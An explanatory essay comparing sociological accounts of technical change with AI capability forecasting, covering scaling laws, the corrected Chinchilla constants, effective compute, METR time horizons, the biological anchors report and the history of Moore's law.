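# What Science and Technology Studies Gets Right and Wrong About Forecasting AI Capabilities

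## What do sociologists of technology and AI forecasters disagree about?

Science and technology studies (STS) is the social and historical study of how people make scientific knowledge and technologies. Its scholars, mostly sociologists, historians and anthropologists, explain a machine by finding out who wanted it, who paid for it and what they expected from it. AI forecasting is a smaller and younger activity. Forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do and when, mostly by measuring how computing power and test results have grown and extending the trend. Many of them work in AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

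Sociologists of technology and AI forecasters both study technical change, and each group tends to think the other leaves out the important part. When forecasters extend a trend to 2035, sociologists want to know who will be paying for it by then, while forecasters who read a sociological history of the same trend usually can't find a prediction of where it goes next. Part of the disagreement is about causes, but much of it arises because people use the word "forecast" for quite different things.

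### Technological determinism

Most STS authors define their work against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In *Introductory essay*, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) distinguish two claims within this view.

One is the claim that new technology causes social change. The historian Lynn White, for example, traced feudalism to the stirrup. He argued that stirrups let a rider charge with a spear and stay on the horse, and that a society of landed knights grew up to support these expensive warriors. MacKenzie and Wajcman answer that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. They still accept that the claim is partly true, because technology is one of several things that affect how people live together.

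Sociologists of technology reject the other claim, that technology changes independently and affects society from outside. Their reason is partly political, because people who believe this claim will ask how to adapt to technology but not how to steer it.

A forecaster needs neither claim. A forecaster who extends a trend assumes only that its drivers will persist for the length of the forecast, and those drivers may be entirely social. MacKenzie and Wajcman themselves argue that competition makes technical change close to compulsory, because neither firms in a competitive market nor states that fear defeat in war can stand still. A steady trend is therefore compatible with a sociological explanation. The sociologist can still fairly ask which arrangements sustain the trend and whether the forecaster has reason to think they will last.

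### How STS authors explain technical change

MacKenzie and Wajcman argue for *social shaping*, the view that social choices and interests influence the content of a technology as well as its use. One of their cases shows why extrapolating from technical progress alone can fail. The German chemical firm I. G. Farben and its predecessors learned to make ammonia by combining chemicals with hydrogen under heat and pressure, then used similar processes to make wood alcohol, and finally petrol from coal. The firm took the last step because the German state wanted to be independent of foreign raw materials in wartime. The American company Du Pont used the same chemistry to make ammonia and wood alcohol but did not go on to petrol, so extending the sequence would have given the right forecast for Germany and the wrong one for the United States.

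Institutions can alter the pace of change as well as its direction. Soviet managers earned rewards for meeting the current quarter's production quotas, and a big innovation threatened those rewards because it required months of retooling. In 1965 reformers tied the rewards to profit instead. But planners still fixed prices, and the most profitable products were old ones that had become cheap to make, so innovation slowed down.

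Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, proposed a more detailed method, the *social construction of technology*. The analyst first identifies the groups for whom a device means something. Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. Sporting riders saw the high-wheeled "penny-farthing" as fast and daring, and makers built ever larger front wheels for them because a larger wheel travels farther with each turn of the pedals. Women and elderly men saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars, which led to designs with a lower wheel and a saddle further back. Pinch and Bijker call this *interpretative flexibility*, meaning that groups differ over what a device is for and whether it works, and these differences lead to different designs.

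*Closure* is the point at which the groups see the problem as solved. People sometimes achieve it, or try to, through rhetoric. Advertisers promised "almost absolute safety" on a bicycle whose height and riding position engineers knew to be hazardous. Closure can also come from redefining the problem. Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem. When riders with air tyres began to win races, the tyre came to be seen as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker point out that nobody had to accept the race track as the proper test of a bicycle, since ordinary roads are different.

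Buyers of supercomputers had a similar disagreement about tests. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reports that nuclear weapons laboratories, code breakers and weather bureaus all wanted a fast machine but differed subtly over what "fast" meant. Even the weapons laboratories ran two very different kinds of program. One divided space into a mesh of cells and repeated the same arithmetic in every cell, which suits a machine that applies one operation to many numbers at once. The other simulated chance events, such as the steps of a nuclear chain reaction, and kept branching according to the latest result. A computer could excel at the first kind and be unremarkable at the second, so no single figure for operations per second could settle which machine was fastest for everybody. MacKenzie describes the history of supercomputing as, in part, a negotiation over the meaning of speed.

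Sheila Jasanoff, a professor of science and technology studies at Harvard, argues that knowledge about the world and the institutions that govern it come into being together, a thesis known as *co-production*. Her *States of Knowledge* (2004) collects studies of how each becomes part of the other. A legal rule for AI models above a certain size would be an example. Researchers measure size because it can be counted and tracks performance. Once the rule is in force, companies have a reason to report the number, and perhaps to stay just below the threshold, which changes the data for later research. *The co-production of knowledge* (2011), a blog post by a colleague of Jasanoff's, explains that the thesis does not say that social context trumps scientific method, a stronger claim with which it is easily confused.

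Jasanoff also introduced the *sociotechnical imaginary* with Sang-Hyun Kim. It is a shared, institutionally backed vision of a desirable future that people hope to reach through technology. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) applied the idea to two late-2024 essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Barkett argues that both men, though competitors, present advanced AI as historically inevitable and their own firms as essential to a good outcome.

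The *sociology of expectations* studies what such promises do. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, held that expectations give technical ventures their momentum, especially before a product has proved its worth, when someone still has to keep investing. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) examined the same mechanism in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. One of them, Harro van Lente, had been writing about it since 1993. In Barkett's summary, a promise attracts money, talent and legitimacy, which make its fulfilment more likely. The general term for this is *performativity*, the power of a description or forecast to change what it describes. MacKenzie sees it in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a microchip, but he adds that many sincerely believed prophecies fail for physical or social reasons.

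### Disputes within STS

STS scholars disagree among themselves. Bijker later wrote that machines work because the relevant groups have accepted them. MacKenzie and Wajcman think this underplays the material world, although they agree that historians should explain why a machine works and not take it for granted. Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, who did the most to develop actor-network theory, want to describe people and things in the same terms, as actors in one network. Harry Collins, who also wrote at length about what computers cannot learn, and Steven Yearley objected that anyone who describes what an electron or a scallop does must borrow the scientists' account of it, which is what the sociologist had set out to explain. The political philosopher Langdon Winner complained that such even-handed analysis ends in moral indifference.

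Few people on any side of these debates believe that society can shape technology at will. MacKenzie and Wajcman preferred the word "shaping" to "construction" because "construction" too easily suggests that nothing solid is there, and their examples include bridges that fall down. In their account of microelectronics, the American military wanted smaller circuits and paid heavily for them, but the integrated circuit won out over the approach the military first favoured. This is a problem for any theory that interests alone decide the outcome, since even a sponsor that rich could not get the technology it ordered. So an AI forecaster who answers STS by insisting that physical and mathematical facts constrain what companies can build is making a point that almost nobody disputes.

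### What AI forecasters measure and why they want dates

Forecasters' basic quantity is *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train or run an AI model. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Models trained with more operations have generally performed better, and the pattern is regular enough that researchers describe it with formulas called scaling laws. Researchers test a model's abilities with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Trend extrapolation* means plotting compute or scores against time, fitting a line and extending it to later dates. The method is appealing because it requires no theory of intelligence and later results can show it to be wrong.

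Safety researchers want dates because precautions take time. A new method for controlling AI systems may need years of research, and a law or a treaty may need longer. Training students and working on fundamentals makes sense if systems able to cause a catastrophe are thirty years off, but improving the safeguards on existing models makes more sense if they are three years off. People who want to steer a technology need to know roughly how long they have, so even a rough date can support the effort that MacKenzie and Wajcman accuse determinism of undermining.

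STS critics often miss that a forecast can be *conditional*, meaning that it states what to expect if a named condition holds. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could kill everyone; one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. They argue that all three camps treat AI's path as predetermined, but their own reading of the texts fits this claim badly in two cases. MIRI asks for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate development, which would be pointless if the path were fixed, and DAIR insists that communities can refuse harmful systems. MIRI's prediction is better described as a conditional forecast of what to expect if developers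 go ahead.

### Four things a forecast can be about

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "AI" standing for several different objects of prediction. The examples below are invented.

| Target | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A measured score | By the end of 2028 a model will answer 90 per cent of the questions in a named accountancy test | The published result |
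| A general capability | By 2030 an AI system will be able to do all the desk work of a competent accountant | Varied trials, and agreement on what the work includes |
| Deployment | By 2032 half of accountancy firms will let AI prepare accounts that no person checks line by line | Surveys and business records |
| A social effect | By 2035 AI will have lowered accountants' pay | Wage statistics, and an argument about what pay would have been otherwise |

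A capability is what a system can do when somebody tests it, while deployment is what people and organisations use it to do. Whether a capability is deployed depends on insurers, professional bodies, managers and customers, so a forecast of deployment is partly a forecast of their behaviour. Trend extrapolation works most directly on test scores, which provide a series of numbers to extend. STS scholars know most about deployment and social effects. They can also add to the discussion of scores, because somebody chose the test and, as the supercomputer buyers show, another group of users might have chosen a different one.

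Slow adoption therefore does not refute a forecast of test scores, and a forecaster can predict scores correctly without understanding the labour market. People on both sides confuse test performance with effects on work without noticing. For example, a critic points to an office where nobody uses the software and concludes that forecasters exaggerated what it can do, while a forecaster sees a score pass the human average and concludes that a profession will disappear.

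### How to compare the two records

Past predictions are hard to compare because STS scholars seldom make any. Their work is mainly explanatory, and some deliberately set aside the question of accuracy. Barkett, for instance, asks what would allow outsiders to contest companies' visions of AI rather than whether those visions will come true. MacKenzie and Wajcman think predictions of technology's social effects are often wrong because the causes are so complicated, but they don't see this as a reason to stop trying.

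There are exceptions. Winner argued that an energy supply based on plutonium might lead states to increase surveillance, for fear of theft, and so erode civil liberties. MacKenzie and Wajcman later noted that the modest amount of fuel recycling that took place had brought no such restrictions. MacKenzie reports a successful prediction by sociologists who held that even mathematical proof depends on trust between people. They expected that a dispute over a proof would eventually end up in court, and one did. Scientists at the British Ministry of Defence had developed a microchip, VIPER, and sought to prove its design correct. A businessman who had licensed the chip sued the ministry when sales disappointed him and computer scientists attacked the claim of proof. His company failed before the case was heard.

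A fair rule is to count a claim as an STS forecast only if someone in the field published it before the outcome and stated what would happen, either outright or under a given condition. This excludes even good explanations written afterwards, as well as predictions that a sympathetic reader could have derived from the theory but nobody did. The same rule must apply to AI forecasters. A remark that AI will be enormously important is too vague to count as a forecast, as is a remark that society will shape it.

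Three tests apply to the remaining claims. The claim must be *specific* enough that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it came true. It must have been made *in advance*. And it must *beat a simple trend line*, which assumes that a quantity keeps changing at its recent rate. Suppose that scores on a benchmark were 20, 35 and 50 per cent in three successive years. The trend line gives 65 for the fourth year. If the true figure is 88, the line missed by 23 points. A forecaster who said 90 missed by only 2, and evidently knew something that the trend did not show. A forecaster who said 65 would have added nothing, even if 65 had been right. For quantities that multiply, such as compute, the line continues the rate of multiplication, so tenfold growth in the past two years implies tenfold growth in the next two. Where there is no series of numbers, the nearest equivalent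 is to assume that things stay as they are.

The VIPER prediction does fairly well by these standards. It named an unusual kind of event before it happened, and nobody would have reached it by assuming that the courts would carry on as usual. But it had no date, and a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can come true but can never be proved wrong. By contrast, a reviewer at a Victorian cycle exhibition predicted clearly and early, but wrongly, that the ugliness of air tyres alone would be "sufficient to prevent their coming into general use".

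Trend lines can also fail. MacKenzie recalls that in the 1960s many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they had for decades, but speeds stopped rising. Anyone who had predicted this at the time, with a reason, would have made a better forecast than the trend line.

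## How do forecasters get from computing power to AI capabilities?

Forecasters of AI progress usually work in three stages. They estimate how many operations a developer will be able to use to train a model, use a fitted formula to estimate the model's prediction error from that number, and then try to infer from the error which tasks the model will be able to do. Researchers have tested the formula far more thoroughly than the last step. Every stage also depends on people's decisions, such as how much to spend or which text to train on, which the forecaster enters as plain numbers.

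### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. It assigns a probability to each possible token. Researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next and drop the minus sign. The average of this number over many tokens is the *loss*. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 13.5 per cent would have a loss of 2.

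In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described training models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The loss fell along a smooth curve, by about 5 per cent with each doubling of the parameters, as long as there was enough text to learn from. The shape of the network hardly mattered. This regularity made it reasonable to forecast from compute, because a laboratory could train a series of small models, fit a curve, and predict the loss of a larger model before training it.

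Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to use additional compute. By their figures, a developer with a hundred times more compute should train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found instead that model size and text should grow at the same rate, so a hundred times more compute should go into a model ten times larger, trained on ten times more text. Part of the disagreement may arise because Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model.

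Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. Researchers find the constants E, A, a, B and b by fitting the curve to many training runs. The training compute C is roughly 6ND, since each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to learn from.

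The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the paper's figures and refitted the formula. It found that the original researchers had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early, and had then rounded the exponents too much. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs.

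| Constant | What it stands for | Original value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Loss that no amount of training removes | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | Size of the penalty for a small model | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | How fast that penalty shrinks as the model grows | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | Size of the penalty for little text | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | How fast that penalty shrinks as the text grows | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

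The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens of text per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for their own model, Chinchilla, based on two other methods, and the corrected constants also give about 20.

Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, or 20 per parameter, so C is about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. With the corrected constants, the penalty for size is 0.082 and the penalty for text is 0.075, so the loss is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. The penalties are nearly equal, as they should be when a developer has divided the compute budget well. With ten times the compute, the model and the text could each be about 3.2 times larger. The penalties would then fall to 0.055 and 0.049, and the loss to 1.921. This removes a third of the avoidable loss, which is less than 3 per cent of the total loss.

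The original constants already give a predicted loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla at its actual size. The curve-fitting error therefore moved the predicted loss by as much as a tenfold increase in compute would.

The advice to scale model size and training text together has held up better than the predictions of loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that the advice still held. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the loss formula describes the training runs used to fit it well, but predicts less accurately as the gap in compute between those runs and the new model widens. This is a problem for forecasters, who mostly want to know about models larger than any that exist.

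The formula also takes N and D as given, but developers choose them and often have commercial reasons not to choose the split with the lowest loss. A smaller model costs less to run for each customer. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that companies therefore overtrain their leading models by up to 100 times relative to the Chinchilla rule. The effect of the choice of text is harder to see because the formula's constants already include it. Besiroglu and colleagues mention one study in which better text shifted the best split towards larger models.

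### From prediction error to tasks

In the worked example, ten times as much compute raised the typical probability of the right token from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. Nobody can tell from this whether the larger model can do a company's accounts. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and passages that require a particular skill may be rare. Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit in a long multiplication, and a model learns to multiply, so that its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to zero. The overall loss falls by only 0.003, about a twentieth of the improvement in the worked example.

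After this stage, called *pretraining*, developers train the model further. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Jared Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers calculate pretraining loss before this further training. Kaplan led the 2020 study with Sam McCandlish and is now chief science officer of Anthropic.

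Models with similar pretraining losses can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on a scale that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

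Forecasters use data on earlier models to link computing power to capabilities. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of doing this. One-step methods fit a curve directly from compute or release date to a benchmark score. Two-step methods first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on which of two answers people prefer, then use it to predict the benchmark score. The paper judges the methods by backtesting, which means fitting a method to older models only and checking it against newer ones.

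The record is patchy because a benchmark stops showing progress once the best models get nearly full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met but have opponents in common. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistician can estimate how able each model is and how hard each test was. The scores of 127 and 149 come from a scale of this kind.

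These methods all assume that the relationship between compute, loss and ability will stay roughly the same, but it may not. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. They found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. 机器之心 notes that the combined capability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

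In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the sudden change, without claiming to know that it is right. OpenAI may have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the bend in the curve reflects one company's engineering trouble, and only someone who knew about the trouble could have predicted the bend. Companies also choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and people there decide which skills to include.

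### Effective compute

An algorithmic improvement lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters count the saving as if it were extra compute. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, a developer who adopts it and keeps the old budget has doubled the *effective compute*:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in leading training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a result that took 10^25 operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10^24 the next. Multiplying the two rates gives 24- to 30-fold annual growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for slightly more than half of that growth.

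Errors in these rates compound over time. If efficiency improved threefold a year rather than sixfold, effective compute would be one-eighth as large after three years. The sixfold figure is hard to check by experiment. Patel and Han trained small models with the publicly known methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

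Several things could explain why the result differs from sixfold. The experiment left out companies' secret methods and all reinforcement learning, and its largest runs used only 10^19 operations. Some methods help much only in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that raises efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. Patel and Han similarly say of their own result that much research on model design has aimed to make very large runs possible, for instance by preventing them from breaking down halfway, and that a test on small models captures little of that benefit.

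The two factors in the formula, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, are not independent. A company that stopped buying chips would also lose some of the benefit of its better algorithms. Training compute grows because boards and investors approve the spending, sometimes because they believe the forecasts, and efficiency grows because companies hire researchers and give them machines for experiments. A forecaster who assumes a constant yearly growth rate is therefore assuming that these people will keep making similar decisions.

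### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

AI companies generally keep their training compute secret from competitors, so outsiders estimate it from prices, numbers of chips and guesses about how fully companies use the chips. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, who now works at Anthropic, wrote that public estimates of the training compute for Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. McCandlish, who also now works at Anthropic, said that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less well than outsiders expect, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

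"Most" allows for the possibility that the strongest models used more. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from outside, made this point in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for an earlier group of Claude models. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the number of chips involved and lowered his estimate of the parameters in use at any one time from 650 billion to 450 billion. Although Anthropic gains from a reputation for efficiency, McCandlish used the same facts to argue for lowering the legal threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

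Disclosing how much compute a model was trained with changes estimates of compute and algorithmic efficiency more than it changes estimates of their product, effective compute. Suppose an outsider believed that training a model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the developer then disclosed that it took 10^26. The model's capabilities are the same, so the missing factor of three must have come from better algorithms. A forecaster who only extends the growth of effective compute can leave the forecast roughly unchanged.

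Forecasts that depend on a shortage of chips need more revision. If compute drives most progress, progress will slow when money, electricity or chip factories reach their limits, and a treaty against very large training runs could also slow it. But progress can continue for some time on companies' existing machines if algorithms drive most of it. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations. In a thread with Nesov, backslashN called this very bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov was less alarmed because the most dangerous abilities may still require that much compute.

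Compute still matters to the forecast. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies also need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, to generate artificial training text and to do reinforcement learning. A forecaster would therefore do better to track a company's whole stock of chips than its largest training run, and would have to ask how managers divide that stock between research, training and paying customers, which no scaling law covers.

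### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known method, the *time horizon*, expresses what an AI agent can do as the length of a task, without using loss. An agent is a model that can take actions such as running programs, and a task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version, uses 228 tasks chosen to capture skills needed in software engineering and research.

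METR first has skilled people attempt the tasks and takes the average time of the successful attempts. Where it has no suitable attempts, it estimates the time. It then runs the agent on the tasks and records which ones it completes. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links the probability of success P to the human time t:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(log h − log t)))

The logarithms are to base 2, so each doubling of t counts as one step. The number s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50 per cent. For example, a hypothetical agent with a horizon of one hour and an s of 0.7 would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a four-hour one. To make a forecast, METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates on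 a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives a doubling time.

METR's time-horizon estimates depend a good deal on people's choices of tasks, skilled workers and the 50 per cent success mark. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. When it revised its tasks and changed its testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, though neither model had changed. METR attributes most such shifts to the tasks and to chance.

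In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human task times used to calculate the horizons. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would affect it, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out because METR may have had stronger people work on the harder tasks.

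The logarithm of human time may also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step.

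By November 2026 the more pressing difficulty was a lack of tasks that the best models fail, because forecasters cannot locate the 50 per cent point without failures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Someone has to invent longer tasks and pay skilled people to spend days on them, so the supply of data for this forecast depends on funding.

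### The biological anchors report of 2020

In 2020, when forecasters had no time-horizon trend to extrapolate, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now at METR, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy. She used the human brain and its evolution to bound her estimate.

The report had six "anchors". For one, Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and multiplied this by a billion seconds, about 32 years, to get 10^24 operations for what a person learns while growing up. At the other extreme, she estimated that all nervous systems over the whole of evolution performed about 10^41 operations. The remaining anchors, which fell mostly in between, combined the size of the brain or the genome with the amounts of data that artificial networks seemed to need. Cotra weighted the anchors to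 produce a probability distribution for the compute required.

She then projected the price of compute, how much developers would be willing to spend on one training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute required. AI could arrive once developers could afford the required compute. The median date was around 2050.

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computing requirement every two to three years, which would shrink it three- to sixfold in five years. That rate turned out to be far too low. At the rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, the requirement would shrink nearly 8,000-fold over the same period.

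Scott Alexander reviewed the report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2026 and considered everything else in it more or less correct. He thinks the mistake was hard to avoid because only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra was writing. She rounded its figure down, but rounding it up would still have produced a date that was much too late.

One reader suspected that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's forecast in advance. If she had started with faster algorithmic progress, the reader argued, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty. When she later shortened her timeline, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that one can say this about anybody who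 makes any claim. He is right that the charge is almost impossible to refute, but the list of changes shows that the model had enough adjustable parts to produce quite different dates. An obvious example is the weights it puts on anchors that lie seventeen orders of magnitude apart.

Cotra explicitly treated spending as a human decision that she had to predict. But she gave algorithmic progress a fixed halving time, as though the computing power needed for a given result would keep falling at the same pace however many researchers the companies hired.

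### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published its AI Futures Model, which calculates the rate of algorithmic progress instead of assuming it. In the model, researchers' work and compute for experiments combine into research effort, which raises algorithmic efficiency. Returns diminish because the easy improvements come first. Efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which the model converts into a time horizon like METR's. Once the horizon is long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers, AI labour adds to research effort and speeds up further progress. In later stages, AI also takes over "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running.

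Forecasters still set several inputs by judgement, including the horizon at which AI could replace the programmers and the value of better research taste. They also assume a path for the growth of compute and research staff. If a company's directors decided to pause training for a year, or to give most of its chips to paying customers, somebody would have to change that path by hand.

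## Was Moore's law a fact of nature or a self-fulfilling prophecy?

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the first version of Moore's law in 1965. The pattern lasted so long that companies began planning their products around it, and sociologists of technology often cite it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Others attribute the trend to the physical properties of silicon, or to falling costs as factories gain experience. The dispute matters to forecasters because each explanation implies a different reason for the trend to stop.

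### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore started from manufacturing costs. In the 1960s a simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it carried, so adding components made each one cheaper. But a bigger circuit was also more likely to contain a flaw, and beyond a certain size the cost of the spoiled chips outweighed the saving. Each manufacturing method therefore had a number of components per chip that made the cost per component lowest. Moore estimated that this number was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965.

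Many engineers doubted that such chips would ever sell widely. Only 10 to 20 per cent of individual transistors worked, so a chip with six of them seemed to have at best one chance in 15,000 of working. Chris Mack, an engineer who specialises in printing circuits onto silicon, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) why that calculation was wrong. A single flaw in the silicon often covers two neighbouring transistors, so putting a second transistor beside the first adds little to the risk of losing the chip.

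Moore plotted five of Fairchild's products, from a single transistor in 1959 to a chip with about 64 components that the company was about to release. The number of components had doubled every year. He extended the line for ten years and got 65,000 components in 1975. In 1975, Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000. That was a five-hundredfold increase, one doubling short of the thousandfold increase he had predicted.

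In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi points out that Moore forecast the number of components per chip that would minimize the cost per component, but checked his forecast against the most complex chip he could find, which Intel withdrew within months. Intel's 8080 microprocessor, from about the same time, had only 4,500 transistors. The objection is fair, because forecasters will usually look accurate if they can choose the test afterwards.

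Moore's second forecast, from 1975, does well on a stricter test. He identified the causes of the growth in components per chip since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area, together a 640-fold increase. He credited the remaining factor of 100 to clever design, such as layouts that wasted less space between components. The new memory chip had no wasted space left to remove, so Moore expected this source of growth to run out and the doubling time to lengthen to two years by about 1980.

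A forecaster in 1975 who started from 32,000 components per chip and assumed the number would keep doubling every year would have predicted 33 million for 1985. With the slowdown Moore expected from 1980, the forecast would have been about 5.8 million. By the mid-1980s Intel had developed a million-bit memory chip with a transistor and a capacitor for each bit, or roughly 2 million components. Moore's forecast was nearly three times that number, and the forecast from yearly doubling was about sixteen times it.

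Moore's reasoning was only partly right. The memory design he was counting on proved too error-prone, Intel dropped it, and the slowdown came almost immediately. But his forecast was more accurate than extrapolating the trend because he knew from working in the industry what made up the trend.

### How regular was the doubling?

Tuomi argues that Moore's law "never was valid". He is partly criticizing the popular version, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months, a figure Moore denied ever giving. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every 18 months would have given nearly 1.5 billion by 2000, but Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million that year. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, which is quite close.

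The two-year version of Moore's law fits the end points much better than the path between them. Tuomi fitted separate trends to Intel's processors and found that the number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months for the first Pentium families. Over five years, the fastest of these rates multiplies the number of transistors nearly sevenfold and the slowest only about twofold. The density of memory chips grew more steadily, doubling about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

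Intel's processors caught up with the two-year doubling trend in the late 1990s, largely because the company began putting memory, which packs transistors more densely, on the same chip. A Celeron processor from June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors. Its successor, a couple of months later, had 19 million, and the added transistors were memory. Whether this was a return to Moore's law or a change in what Intel was counting is partly a matter of judgment.

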